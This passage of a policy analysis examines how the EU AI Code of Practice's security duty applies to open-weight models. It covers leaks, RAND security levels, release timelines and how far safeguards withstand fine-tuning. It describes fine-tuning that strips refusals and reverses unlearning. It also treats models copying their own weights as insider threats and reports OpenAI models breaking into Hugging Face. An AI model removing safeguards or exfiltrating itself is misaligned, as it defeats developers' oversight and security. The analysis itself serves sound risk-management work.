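The guarded version should probably not be exempt either. The Code lists capabilities separately from propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways), and a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The Code's evaluation rules list refusals among the problems that can artificially lower a capability estimate, and they require testers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. Anyone able to steal the weights could probably fine-tune them to remove the refusals, so 64 is a better measure of the guarded version's cyber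 capability than 20.

Modified versions of the open rival count too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that people had fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. If someone has published a version of the rival without refusals and it scores 67 in cyber, the new model's 64 is inferior after all. But a single downloadable version must be ahead on every relevant risk, so the provider cannot take the cyber score from one modified version and the biology score from another.

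### When a model overtakes its open rivals

A model's capabilities grow during training, so it can start exempt and lose the exemption before training ends. Suppose the unfiltered model in the example trains for 100 days. Its invented cyber score is 35 on day 25, 50 on day 50, 59 on day 75 and 64 on day 100, while the open rival's score stays at 60. If its score rises steadily between tests, it passes the rival's on about day 80.

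A developer that tests every 25 days would discover this on day 100. By then, on the risk-by-risk reading, the duty to protect the weights would have applied for about 20 days. Testing more often would shorten the delay but not solve the problem, because a company cannot immediately vet its staff, restrict access to its data centres and trace every copy of the weights. An attacker who broke in on day 60, when the model was still exempt, could also stay in the network and copy the finished weights.

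Protection therefore has to be in place before the model becomes capable enough to lose its exemption. The Code allows signatories to introduce security measures in stages as capabilities increase, but it requires the Security Goal, the provider's written statement of which attackers its protection must withstand, to take account of current and expected capabilities. Read literally, the exemption covers this planning requirement too. However, the full commitment applies as soon as the exemption ends, so a provider that has made no preparations will immediately be in breach.

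A closed model that needs protection at launch may later become exempt if an open systemic-risk model overtakes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the lag between open-weight models and the leading closed models at less than one year and found it had shortened, so the exemption may come about a year after launch.

The exemption is little help to a developer that wants to publish the most capable open model, because the model must surpass every open rival before release, and its weights are then worth stealing. A developer whose model will remain less capable than an existing open one may be exempt throughout training.

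### A stolen model posted online

Read literally, the comparison exemption could apply even if the stronger model's weights were stolen and posted online, because it requires that model to be "publicly available for download" but does not require the owner's consent. A leak of a leading closed model could therefore immediately exempt every weaker model from the security duty. The exemption's purpose partly supports this reading, since a criminal who can download the stronger model has less reason to steal a weaker one.

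But it would be strange if one company's security failure relaxed its competitors' duties, when Commitment 6 exists partly to prevent unauthorised releases. A signatory could also struggle to prove that its own model is inferior to the leaked one, because the leaked file may be incomplete or disappear after a few days, and the signatory may have no lawful way to download and test it.

The most defensible interpretation is that a leaked model counts as publicly available only if the public can obtain it easily and has lasting access to it. A cautious provider would rely on a lawfully published model instead.

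The Code ends the security duty when a model's weights are made public, but it does not specify who must publish them. On a literal reading, a thief could end the provider's duty by uploading the stolen weights. A sensible limit is that the duty continues while only the thieves and their customers have the weights. Once copies are widely available, guarding those weights achieves nothing, but the provider must still protect more capable versions that did not leak. The end of the duty would not excuse an earlier failure to protect the model, and a signatory would still have to report the theft if it was a serious incident.

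### When publication ends the duty

In the simplest case, the security duty ends when a developer uploads the complete weights of its finished model to a public website. The duty does not resume if the developer deletes the page an hour later, because its endpoint has already passed.

#### Gated downloads

Some developers ask people to fill in a form before they can download a model. The weights are still publicly available in the ordinary sense if everyone who accepts the terms gets them automatically, but not if the developer approves applicants individually and rejects some. The Code supports this distinction by listing access for vetted users and delayed publication of the weights as ways of staging a release. Weights that a provider shares only with selected researchers or business partners therefore still need protection.

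Model weights sold for download can still be publicly available, because anyone who pays can obtain them. Charging may disqualify the provider from the Act's open-source exemptions, but the Code lifts the security duty once the weights are publicly available, even without a free licence.

#### Partial releases

The Code's endpoint for the security duty refers to a model's parameters, with no suggestion that publishing only some of them is enough. If a developer publishes the part of a model that processes text but withholds the part that processes images, it should keep protecting the withheld part. Publishing a small model also does not end the duty for a larger one in the same family.

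The duty is harder to settle for private versions of a published model. The rule about single model versions applies to comparisons, so it does not cover the release endpoint. Under the glossary's general rule, "model" covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. On that reading, publishing a guarded version does not automatically end the duty for an unguarded version the developer has kept.

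The comparison exemption may apply if the private version is weaker than the published one, but not if they are equal. A developer could therefore have to secure a private version without safeguards, even if it adds almost nothing to what the public can make by fine-tuning the published weights. The Code's principle of proportionality would justify lighter protection in that case, but not an automatic exemption.

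#### Earlier checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training. Once the finished model is public, most of its earlier checkpoints are less capable than a downloadable model and so qualify for the comparison exemption. The developer can use its own release for the comparison, because Commitment 6 does not require the open model to come from another company.

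An exception arises when a developer trains a model to forget dangerous biology before publishing it. An older checkpoint that still has this knowledge is more dangerous than the published model, even if it is worse at everything else. On the risk-by-risk reading, the developer has to protect or securely delete that checkpoint. Publishing an early checkpoint also does not end the duty for a stronger model that the developer is still training.

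#### Compressed versions

Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Using half a byte per weight instead of two bytes, for example, reduces a model to a quarter of its size. Compression usually makes a model slightly less accurate.

A developer that publishes the full weights has no reason to guard a private compressed version, because anyone can make one. If it publishes only the compressed version, the original weights remain private and are probably a little more capable. Read literally, the Code still requires the developer to protect the original, but a thief would gain little from the extra capability, so proportionality again supports lighter measures.

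#### Secure deletion

Deletion ends the duty only if it is secure. Deleting the main file is not enough if backups or copies at a cloud company remain, because someone could still steal them. A developer that wants to stop protecting an abandoned model therefore needs to know where every copy is.

### Whether the exemption also satisfies the Act

A signatory that correctly applies the comparison exemption has followed the Code, but it is less certain that the signatory has also met its duty under Article 55(1)(d) of the Act.

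The Commission has approved the Code, which contains the exemption, so it would have difficulty fining a signatory for relying on the exemption in good faith. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that an opinion of 1 August 2025 found that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* says that the approved Code addresses the cybersecurity duty.

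But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the Code as guidance on existing obligations that does not create or extend any. By the same logic, a voluntary code cannot remove a duty the Act imposes.

Read literally, Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate protection for every systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure. The word "adequate" allows a provider to do less for a model few people would want to steal, but it is harder to read it as allowing no protection at all. Yet the comparison exemption lifts the entire commitment, including protection of the infrastructure.

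Recital 115 and Article 56 of the Act favour the exemption, since the recital qualifies security with "if appropriate" and the article requires measures under codes of practice to be proportionate to the risks. Other parts of the Act weigh against it. Article 55 has no open-source exemption, unlike Articles 53 and 54, and an automatic exemption from one duty partly bypasses the Act's own procedure for contesting a model's systemic-risk status.

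The purposive argument is strongest for theft, because criminals gain little by stealing a model if they can already download one that is better for every dangerous purpose. It is less persuasive for other attacks. Someone who breaks into a provider's systems could tamper with a model that millions of people use, and a better open model would not protect those users. Recital 115 covers unauthorised access and the circumvention of safety measures as well as theft, so the Act's purpose is wider than the reasoning behind the exemption.

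These arguments suggest that the exemption can justify omitting special measures against theft of the weights, but not dropping basic protection against intrusion and tampering. This is an interpretation, and the AI Office or the Court of Justice could adopt one more favourable to signatories. The AI Office has shown some caution about a related argument. CADE reports that, at the taskforce meeting in July 2026, the Office said companies should use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Such clauses cover cases in which a provider considers advancing its own models because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe ones. The comparison exemption also relies on what others have already released, but it is part of the Code, so the AI Office's remark does not directly limit it.

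Ending the duty when the weights are released publicly is easier to reconcile with the Act, because a duty of "adequate" protection cannot sensibly require a provider to keep public weights secret. The provider's infrastructure may still need protection, for example because the company also runs the published model for customers or stores a stronger model on the same machines.

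## Protecting the weights until release day

Before release, the weights of a future open model are as secret as those of a closed one, and a theft can do harm that the planned release would not. Above all, the developer loses the option not to publish. If final tests show that the model is too good at planning cyberattacks, the developer can cancel the release or retrain the model, but neither decision affects a stolen copy.

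Protecting the weights matters right up to release day. A developer may be only 80% sure that it will publish. If a thief copies the weights a week before the planned date, there is an 80% chance that the thief gets the model just a week early, and a 20% chance that the thief gets a model the developer decides not to release.

The developer also needs time to finish testing. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. A theft before release could likewise put a model in other people's hands before the developer had finished testing it.

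A developer will keep some models private even after the release. These may include a version without safeguards and a stronger model that it sells only through its servers. If they are on the same network as the model due for release, an intruder looking for one may find the others.

### Past leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND on how to prevent such thefts, cites this leak. RAND counted one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of a leading model.

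The other leak it cited was of a Mistral model that appeared online in January 2024 under the name Miqu. Some users suspected Mistral had leaked it on purpose. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 and shared with a few customers. Even so, The Decoder reported that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published.

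Miqu leaked through a customer that Mistral had authorised to hold it, and LLaMA leaked after Meta began sharing it with outside researchers. Leaks through outsiders with access are a particular danger for open releases, because developers often give partners the weights early so that everything works on launch day. But two known leaks are poor evidence of how often theft happens, and RAND warns that the most capable attackers usually go undetected for years.

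An attacker can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. An open-weight developer faces this problem before release only if outsiders can already query the model. Keeping a registry of the weights or encrypting them would not prevent it.

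### Writing the Security Goal

Under Commitment 6 of the Code, a signatory first writes a Security Goal, which must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects.

The Code's minimum standard is protection against outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. They can start work during training, so keeping the weights secret for only a short time before release gives little protection.

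Insiders include senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who get hired. The definition also covers accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of secure storage. Perrigo reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that OpenAI's staff took several days to notice that their models had broken into Hugging Face. The incident makes the threat of a model acting as an insider much more credible, although it was not a theft of weights.

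The signatory must decide for itself whether to include foreign intelligence services among the "other expected threat actors". A state that wants only the model due for release can wait a few months and download it. A state has more reason to attack if the developer also holds an unguarded version or a stronger private model. A developer with either should address states in its Security Goal, even if only to explain why it does not expect them to attack.

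AI is also increasing the number of people who could mount an attack at the Code's minimum level. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI agents available in April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without expertise, than the language models of 2025 had. The Code's minimum attacker is "roughly comparable" to ten professionals, so a smaller group with good agents could reach that level. The required protection stays the same, but developers should expect more attempts to break it.

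A Security Goal for an open release can be short. It could commit the developer to protecting every unpublished version, including copies held by partners, against a criminal group of the minimum size set in the Code, any single person with authorised access, and the model itself. It should also state when protection ends for each version, since some versions will remain private after launch.

### Which RAND level matches the Code

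RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system at each level should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions.

| Level | Attacker | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
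| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources | One year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with a leading state's resources | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The Code's description of outside attackers matches SL3's almost word for word, with euros in place of dollars. SL3 also covers insiders, which SL2 does not, and RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A signatory whose Security Goal only meets the Code's minimum is therefore aiming for about SL3. If it expects attacks by capable states, it needs at least SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first version of a data centre standard for SL5, the highest level.

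The Code does not require SL3 by name, and its list of measures differs from RAND's. The Code includes confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, where "appropriate". RAND introduces this only at SL4. RAND's SL3 includes decoy systems that expose intruders and two independent layers of security, neither of which is on the Code's list. RAND cautions that its lists are not a compliance standard. A signatory can use SL3 to check its plans, but it must still show that its own measures meet its Security Goal.

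### What Appendix 4 requires

Appendix 4 of the Code lists security objectives and at least one measure for each. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its Model Report.

The first group of objectives covers ordinary company security, such as multi-factor authentication, separate guest networks, email filtering, rules for portable drives and regular software updates. These measures protect the whole company, so a developer that already has them spends little extra on a new model.

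#### A registry of copies

The developer must keep a secure registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. It must also control access to those devices and set up alerts for any copying of weights to a device it does not manage.

Weights are hard to protect before release because training produces many copies. A developer that saves one checkpoint a day during a 100-day run has 100 sets of weights, not counting backups. Researchers may also make copies for experiments. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

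#### Encryption

The Code requires encryption of at least 256-bit strength for weights in storage or in transit. The keys should be on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to store them safely. Software may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so someone who steals a drive cannot use the weights on it.

Encrypting the weights in storage does not protect them while the model is running, because the chips normally need them decrypted. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during that time.

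#### Limits on access

Only the people and software that need the weights should have access to them, and the developer must check who and what has access at least every six months. That is too slow for an open release. If a model stays secret for eight months, a developer that follows the minimum may check only once, and someone who left the project in the first month could keep access until the sixth. Checking monthly would take little work.

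Access to the data centre should likewise be limited to staff who need to be there, and the developer must regularly inspect the building for intruders and unauthorised devices.

#### Hardened interfaces

Most researchers need to use a model but don't need to copy its weights, so the Code calls for interfaces that make copying difficult, a security review of any software that has access to the weights, and a limit on how many people can access them without going through these interfaces.

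One suggested method is to limit how fast data can leave. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the interface allows only 100 kilobytes per second, the same copy takes about 116 days, and by then the developer may have published the model. A research team reading the model's text output would hardly notice the limit.

A thief who first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size needs only 29 days to extract them, and someone who carries them out on a drive avoids the limit altogether.

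#### Staff and models as insiders

The developer must run background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably obtain it. It must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. It must run the model in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the network, to stop the model from copying itself out. It must also check training data for signs of tampering, since an insider may try to sabotage the model.

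#### Outside review and red-teaming

A developer can be wrong about its own security, so Appendix 4 requires it to test whether the measures work. This should include frequent red-teaming, in which specialists try to break in as an attacker would. The developer also needs software that detects intruders, a team that responds to its alerts, and a secure way for outsiders to report problems.

The Code requires independent security reviews only if the company's internal expertise is inadequate. A large developer could argue that its own team is good enough, but it would then lack outside evidence, which would be the most useful kind if the AI Office doubted its claims.

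### How much to spend on a few months of secrecy

Most developers build more than one model, so SL3 security built for a model that will be public by the summer can also protect later ones. If a company starts a new model every six months and each takes eight months to reach publication, it always has at least one secret model, and for two months in every six it has two. Such a company should budget for permanent protection, using the same registry, vetted staff and secure servers for each model.

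A company that plans a single release has a better case for renting secure facilities and keeping very few copies of the weights. It can also shorten the time the weights must stay secret, but only by working faster, since skipping tests to save on security would defeat the purpose.

Most companies that can train a systemic-risk model can probably afford SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could achieve it without becoming a very different kind of organisation, even for research methods, which are harder to protect than weights. They expect SL4 and SL5 to reshape how an organisation works, and some measures at those levels may need government help. That is a lot to require for a model that will soon be free to download. A developer that needs such protection for a stronger private model should keep the two models on separate systems.

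The Code lets a signatory introduce its measures in stages, but the developer needs the registry from the first checkpoint and should secure the network and start background checks before the main training run.

The developer can add confidential computing and strict limits on data leaving the system later, when the checkpoints become worth stealing. It should tie these steps to test results or training compute, with some margin. A plan to add them "before release" would leave the finished weights exposed throughout testing.

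### Sharing weights before launch

Several outside groups may want the weights before public release. Appendix 4 has no separate rules for these groups, but the registry must cover "all devices and locations", including theirs. The developer should give each group only the access it needs to do its job.

Independent evaluators need deep access to the model, which can mean seeing its internal calculations or using a version with few safeguards, depending on the test. The Code requires them to have suitable information-security procedures, and the background-check rule still applies to anyone who could obtain the weights. Evaluators can often work without being given a file they can copy, either through a remote interface, on the developer's premises or on hardware that the developer supplies.

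Hosting companies need the full files, but they don't need to be able to read them before launch. The developer can upload encrypted weights a few days early and keep the key until release. This limits the damage if someone breaks into the host, as the OpenAI models did at Hugging Face. The host can test its servers with a dummy file of the same size.

Makers of chips and inference software want the new model to run fast on their products. Speed depends mainly on the architecture and the size of the calculations, so the developer can send them a copy with the same architecture but random weights. This works less well for mixture-of-experts models, because the trained weights determine how evenly the work is spread among the experts. These partners need the real weights to measure how much accuracy a compressed version loses, but they can run that test on the developer's machines.

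Customers with early access are the hardest group to control, as the Miqu leak showed. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at half a byte per weight takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. The developer can watermark each customer's copy differently, which helps to identify the source of a leak but does not prevent one. Early access for customers in the EU may also count as placing the model on the market, in which case the Model Report would be due before that access begins.

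### A timeline from mid-training to publication

Suppose a signatory plans to publish a new systemic-risk model on 27 July 2027. It notifies the Commission on 4 January and trains the model from 18 January to 30 April. Under the Code, it has until 1 February, four weeks after the notification, to confirm its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages risks across its models. It must then give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days.

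The remaining dates are invented, except for deadlines set by the Code. The table's last column shows what the developer can add to its Model Report at each stage.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Entry for the Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Halfway through training, test scores approach those of the best open model. All Appendix 4 measures take effect. | The Security Goal and the measures in force |
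| 30 April | Training ends. The developer securely deletes checkpoints it no longer needs. | Any replaced measures, with reasons |
| 10–28 May | An outside firm reviews security and tries to steal a dummy copy. | The firm's report, if available |
| 31 May | Chip makers receive a copy with random weights. | None, because no real weights leave |
| 7 June–2 July | Independent evaluators test the model on the developer's hardware for 20 business days. | The access and resources they received |
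| 12 July | The developer decides to publish. | The reasons for proceeding |
| 20 July | The hosting company receives encrypted files without the key. | The measures for this transfer |
| 27 July | The developer releases the key and the weights become public. | Deadline for the full report |
| 17 August | | Latest date for the security entries if the AI Office accepts a delay |

In the security part of the report, the developer must explain how its measures meet the Security Goal and how far they match relevant standards or guidance. The Code gives RAND's 2024 study as an example of such guidance. The developer must also describe any new security measures it plans for future versions over the following six months. A small or medium-sized company may provide less detail.

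The deadlines make the Model Report a weak check on an open release. The developer need not submit it to the AI Office until the day the weights become public. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, it may accept an interim report that day and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risk landscape, but it need not include the security entries. The AI Office may therefore first read how the developer protected the weights three weeks after their release.

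The framework arrives much earlier, but it describes security only at a high level. To prevent a theft, the AI Office has to ask questions during training. The full report is still useful for judging whether the developer kept its commitments and for planning how to protect its next model.

### An untracked copy at a partner

Suppose on 5 July the developer makes an exception and sends the real weights to a chip maker, which wants to test a compressed version in its own laboratory. The registry lists one server there. On Friday 9 July an engineer copies the files to a workstation to run a test over the weekend. The engineer means no harm, but the registry is now incomplete and the developer's alerts do not cover the second machine.

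If the contract gives the developer access to the server's logs, the developer may notice a one-terabyte transfer with no matching entry in the registry. Otherwise, the error may surface when the chip maker confirms that it has deleted one copy but its own records show two. In the worst case, the developer finds out from a forum post, and only a watermark would show whose copy it was.

The developer should disconnect the workstation and preserve its logs before anyone wipes the drive. It then has to find out who could reach the machine and whether the files went any further. If an outsider got them, the developer may have only five days to report the theft to the AI Office.

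A leak also creates pressure to publish early, because the weights are already out. The developer should first find out how far they have spread. If only a few people have them, publishing early would be a mistake, because it would give everyone else the model before its tests are finished.

### What developers disclose about their security

Outsiders have little information for comparing developers' security. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove details that would help an attacker. These omissions are reasonable, but they also make it easy to hide poor security.

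Developers can at least name the security level they are aiming for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider that sets its security for misuse risks "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2". The reviewers considered this wording vague. SL2 is also one level below what is needed against the Code's minimum attacker, and it does not cover insiders. A signatory with that target would need stronger measures to meet Commitment 6, whether or not it publishes its weights.

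Much of the guidance also assumes that the weights will stay private. The FAR.AI talk excludes open weights as "a whole other situation", and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies once a model is public. Neither covers the weeks before launch, when a developer may send files to hosts and chip makers. A useful framework from an open-weight developer would therefore state who receives real weights before release, how the developer tracks those copies, and which versions it will keep protecting afterwards.

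## Deciding whether the weights can be published

Publishing a model's weights ends the security duty under the Code. The protection that encryption, background checks and guarded buildings provided before then has to come from the decision whether to publish. Signatories make that decision under Commitments 4 and 5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. A developer that has not signed the Code has only Article 55(1) of the Act to follow, which does not prescribe a method.

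### Setting the limit

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must explain in its framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks that every signatory has to consider, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The framework also describes the safeguards the signatory would need at each tier.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of measurement. The US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking flawed software. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open models. But TechInformed reported that in 41 tasks involving the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models in the comparison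 did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 would therefore show a clear advance if tiers were based on the total score, but would still be far from reaching a tier that required running such code.

The Code has each developer define its own tiers, so a developer that wants to publish could set its limit just above its own model's score. The main check is that the developer must justify the tiers in the framework, which the AI Office receives before release.

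The developer must also add a safety margin to allow for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that underestimate the model and safeguards that people get around. An open release needs a wider margin than a hosted one because all of this is harder to predict when outsiders can keep training the model with methods that did not exist when the developer tested it.

Suppose a developer will accept a cyber score of up to 70 out of 100 in a model with no working safeguards. It sets a margin of 8 points, so the model may score at most 62. It then measures several versions, with these invented results:

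| Version tested | Cyber score |
|---|---|
| The model as customers would meet it, with refusals | 18 |
| The same model without refusals | 57 |
| The same model without refusals, trained further for hacking | 66 |
| A model built from filtered data, after the same further training | 54 |

The developer could offer the original model through its own servers if its filters and account controls work well, but it could not publish the weights, because an attacker could raise the score to 66. The model built from filtered data passes, with a score of 54. A developer that tested only the version it planned to release would see a score of 18 and wrongly conclude that publication was safe.

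### Deciding before the upload

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

An open-weight developer cannot count on withdrawing or recalling a model, so it has to decide correctly before uploading the weights. The same measure also covers risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. Because the developer cannot tighten its controls after release, it should consider the risks for as long as the model is likely to be worth misusing.

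The developer explains its decision in the Model Report. It must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also estimate the risks both with safeguards in place and when testers draw out the model's full abilities, and compare the two. For an open release, the second estimate should carry more weight.

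A developer that first offers a model as a hosted service may have justified that release by pointing to the service's filters. That justification fails once the weights are public, so the developer needs a new one before publishing them. The Code supports this reading because it lists release and distribution strategies among the sources of systemic risk.

### Which safeguards last

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. The developer must take its release strategy into account, so a safeguard that is adequate for a hosted model can be inadequate for an open one.

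| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | In downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Check every request | Gone, unless the user chooses to run them |
| Logs and account bans | Work | Gone |
| Staged access | Works | Ends on publication |
| Trained refusals | Stop many users | Fine-tuning can remove them |
| Unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget | Stops many users | Fine-tuning often brings the knowledge back |
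| Filtering the training data | Works | Lasts best, but users can supply the missing information |

A filter is still worth publishing as a separate program, although a determined attacker will not install it. Companies that build products on the model have good reasons to use one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that such additions help to prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers.

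The results for unlearning are worse. The same framework reports that unlearning has tended to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, and that a small amount of fine-tuning has defeated the best methods. Even when unlearning succeeds, a user can supply the missing facts in a prompt. Other researchers have designed defences to withstand fine-tuning, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that several fail against simple attacks. Safeguards with mathematical guarantees are at an earlier stage, and nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model.

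Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's safeguards, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for modified models. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents might therefore make it less safe without meaning to.

The Code requires a signatory to test its safeguards against fine-tuning to the extent that its decision to publish depends on them. A developer can therefore justify publication by showing either that the safeguards hold or that the risks are acceptable even if every safeguard fails.

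### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI took the latter route with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

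The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's best methods, which few attackers could match, to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. It was also still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3.

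Training the model for hacking made little difference because most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. It completed none of the attacks on simulated networks unless the researchers gave it hints.

OpenAI set its limit in advance at what it calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The company also compared the model with other open models, but Wallace and colleagues cautioned that developers should consider absolute risk too.

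This is close to what Measure 4.1 requires, because OpenAI measured what an attacker could turn the model into. It would not satisfy the Code alone, since the study did not cover manipulation or loss of control. The researchers also acknowledged that their training data was limited and their tools fairly simple, and they did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker at the end of 2026 has better tools than the researchers had, which is a good reason for a wide safety margin.

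According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there was no other known frontier open-weight model, as of August 2026, whose developer had published results of adversarial fine-tuning before release. A signatory that releases the weights of a systemic-risk model would therefore have to do more than most publishers of open weights have reported doing.

### Filtering the training data

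A developer that cannot show that its model is acceptable with its safeguards stripped out needs a safeguard that lasts after release. The best evidence for one comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model is harder to misuse when hazardous biology is left out of its training data than when it is trained on that material and then trained to refuse requests for it.

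The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model used the full data. For the others, the researchers searched every document for terms linked to hazardous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two such terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier, which restored those it classed as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

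The questions used to measure the effect of filtering covered biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder format, which does not list the possible answers for the model to compare. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring back the hazardous knowledge either.

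This is a strong result, but against a fairly weak attack. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $150 at an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour. OpenAI gave its imaginary attacker a budget of at least $1 million. The attack's training data was about 0.05% as large as the original training set. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a filtered model would withstand a well-funded group.

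The filtered models could also use hazardous information if someone included it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information with a search tool may not need the model. This is less reassuring for a stronger model, which could explain documents that a novice would not understand. A safeguard applied after training made the models worse at using such information, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and hazardous information in the prompt.

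OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. The two findings are compatible because a model can learn a fact from the documents that remain. They suggest that a developer has to remove nearly all the relevant material.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that thorough filtering can discard a lot of good data if it removes whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless ones. It proposes filtering individual tokens instead. The Code's recitals favour this kind of precision, giving the example of reducing biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value for medicine.

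### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar for hacking on a far larger model, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights. Baptista (2026) reported the move in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, amid growing fears that autonomous AI could make hacking much worse. Moonshot has not signed the Code, but its figures are useful for anyone who has to apply Measure 5.1.

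Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's in-house hacking test, which uses real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. The cuts doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still much better at hacking.

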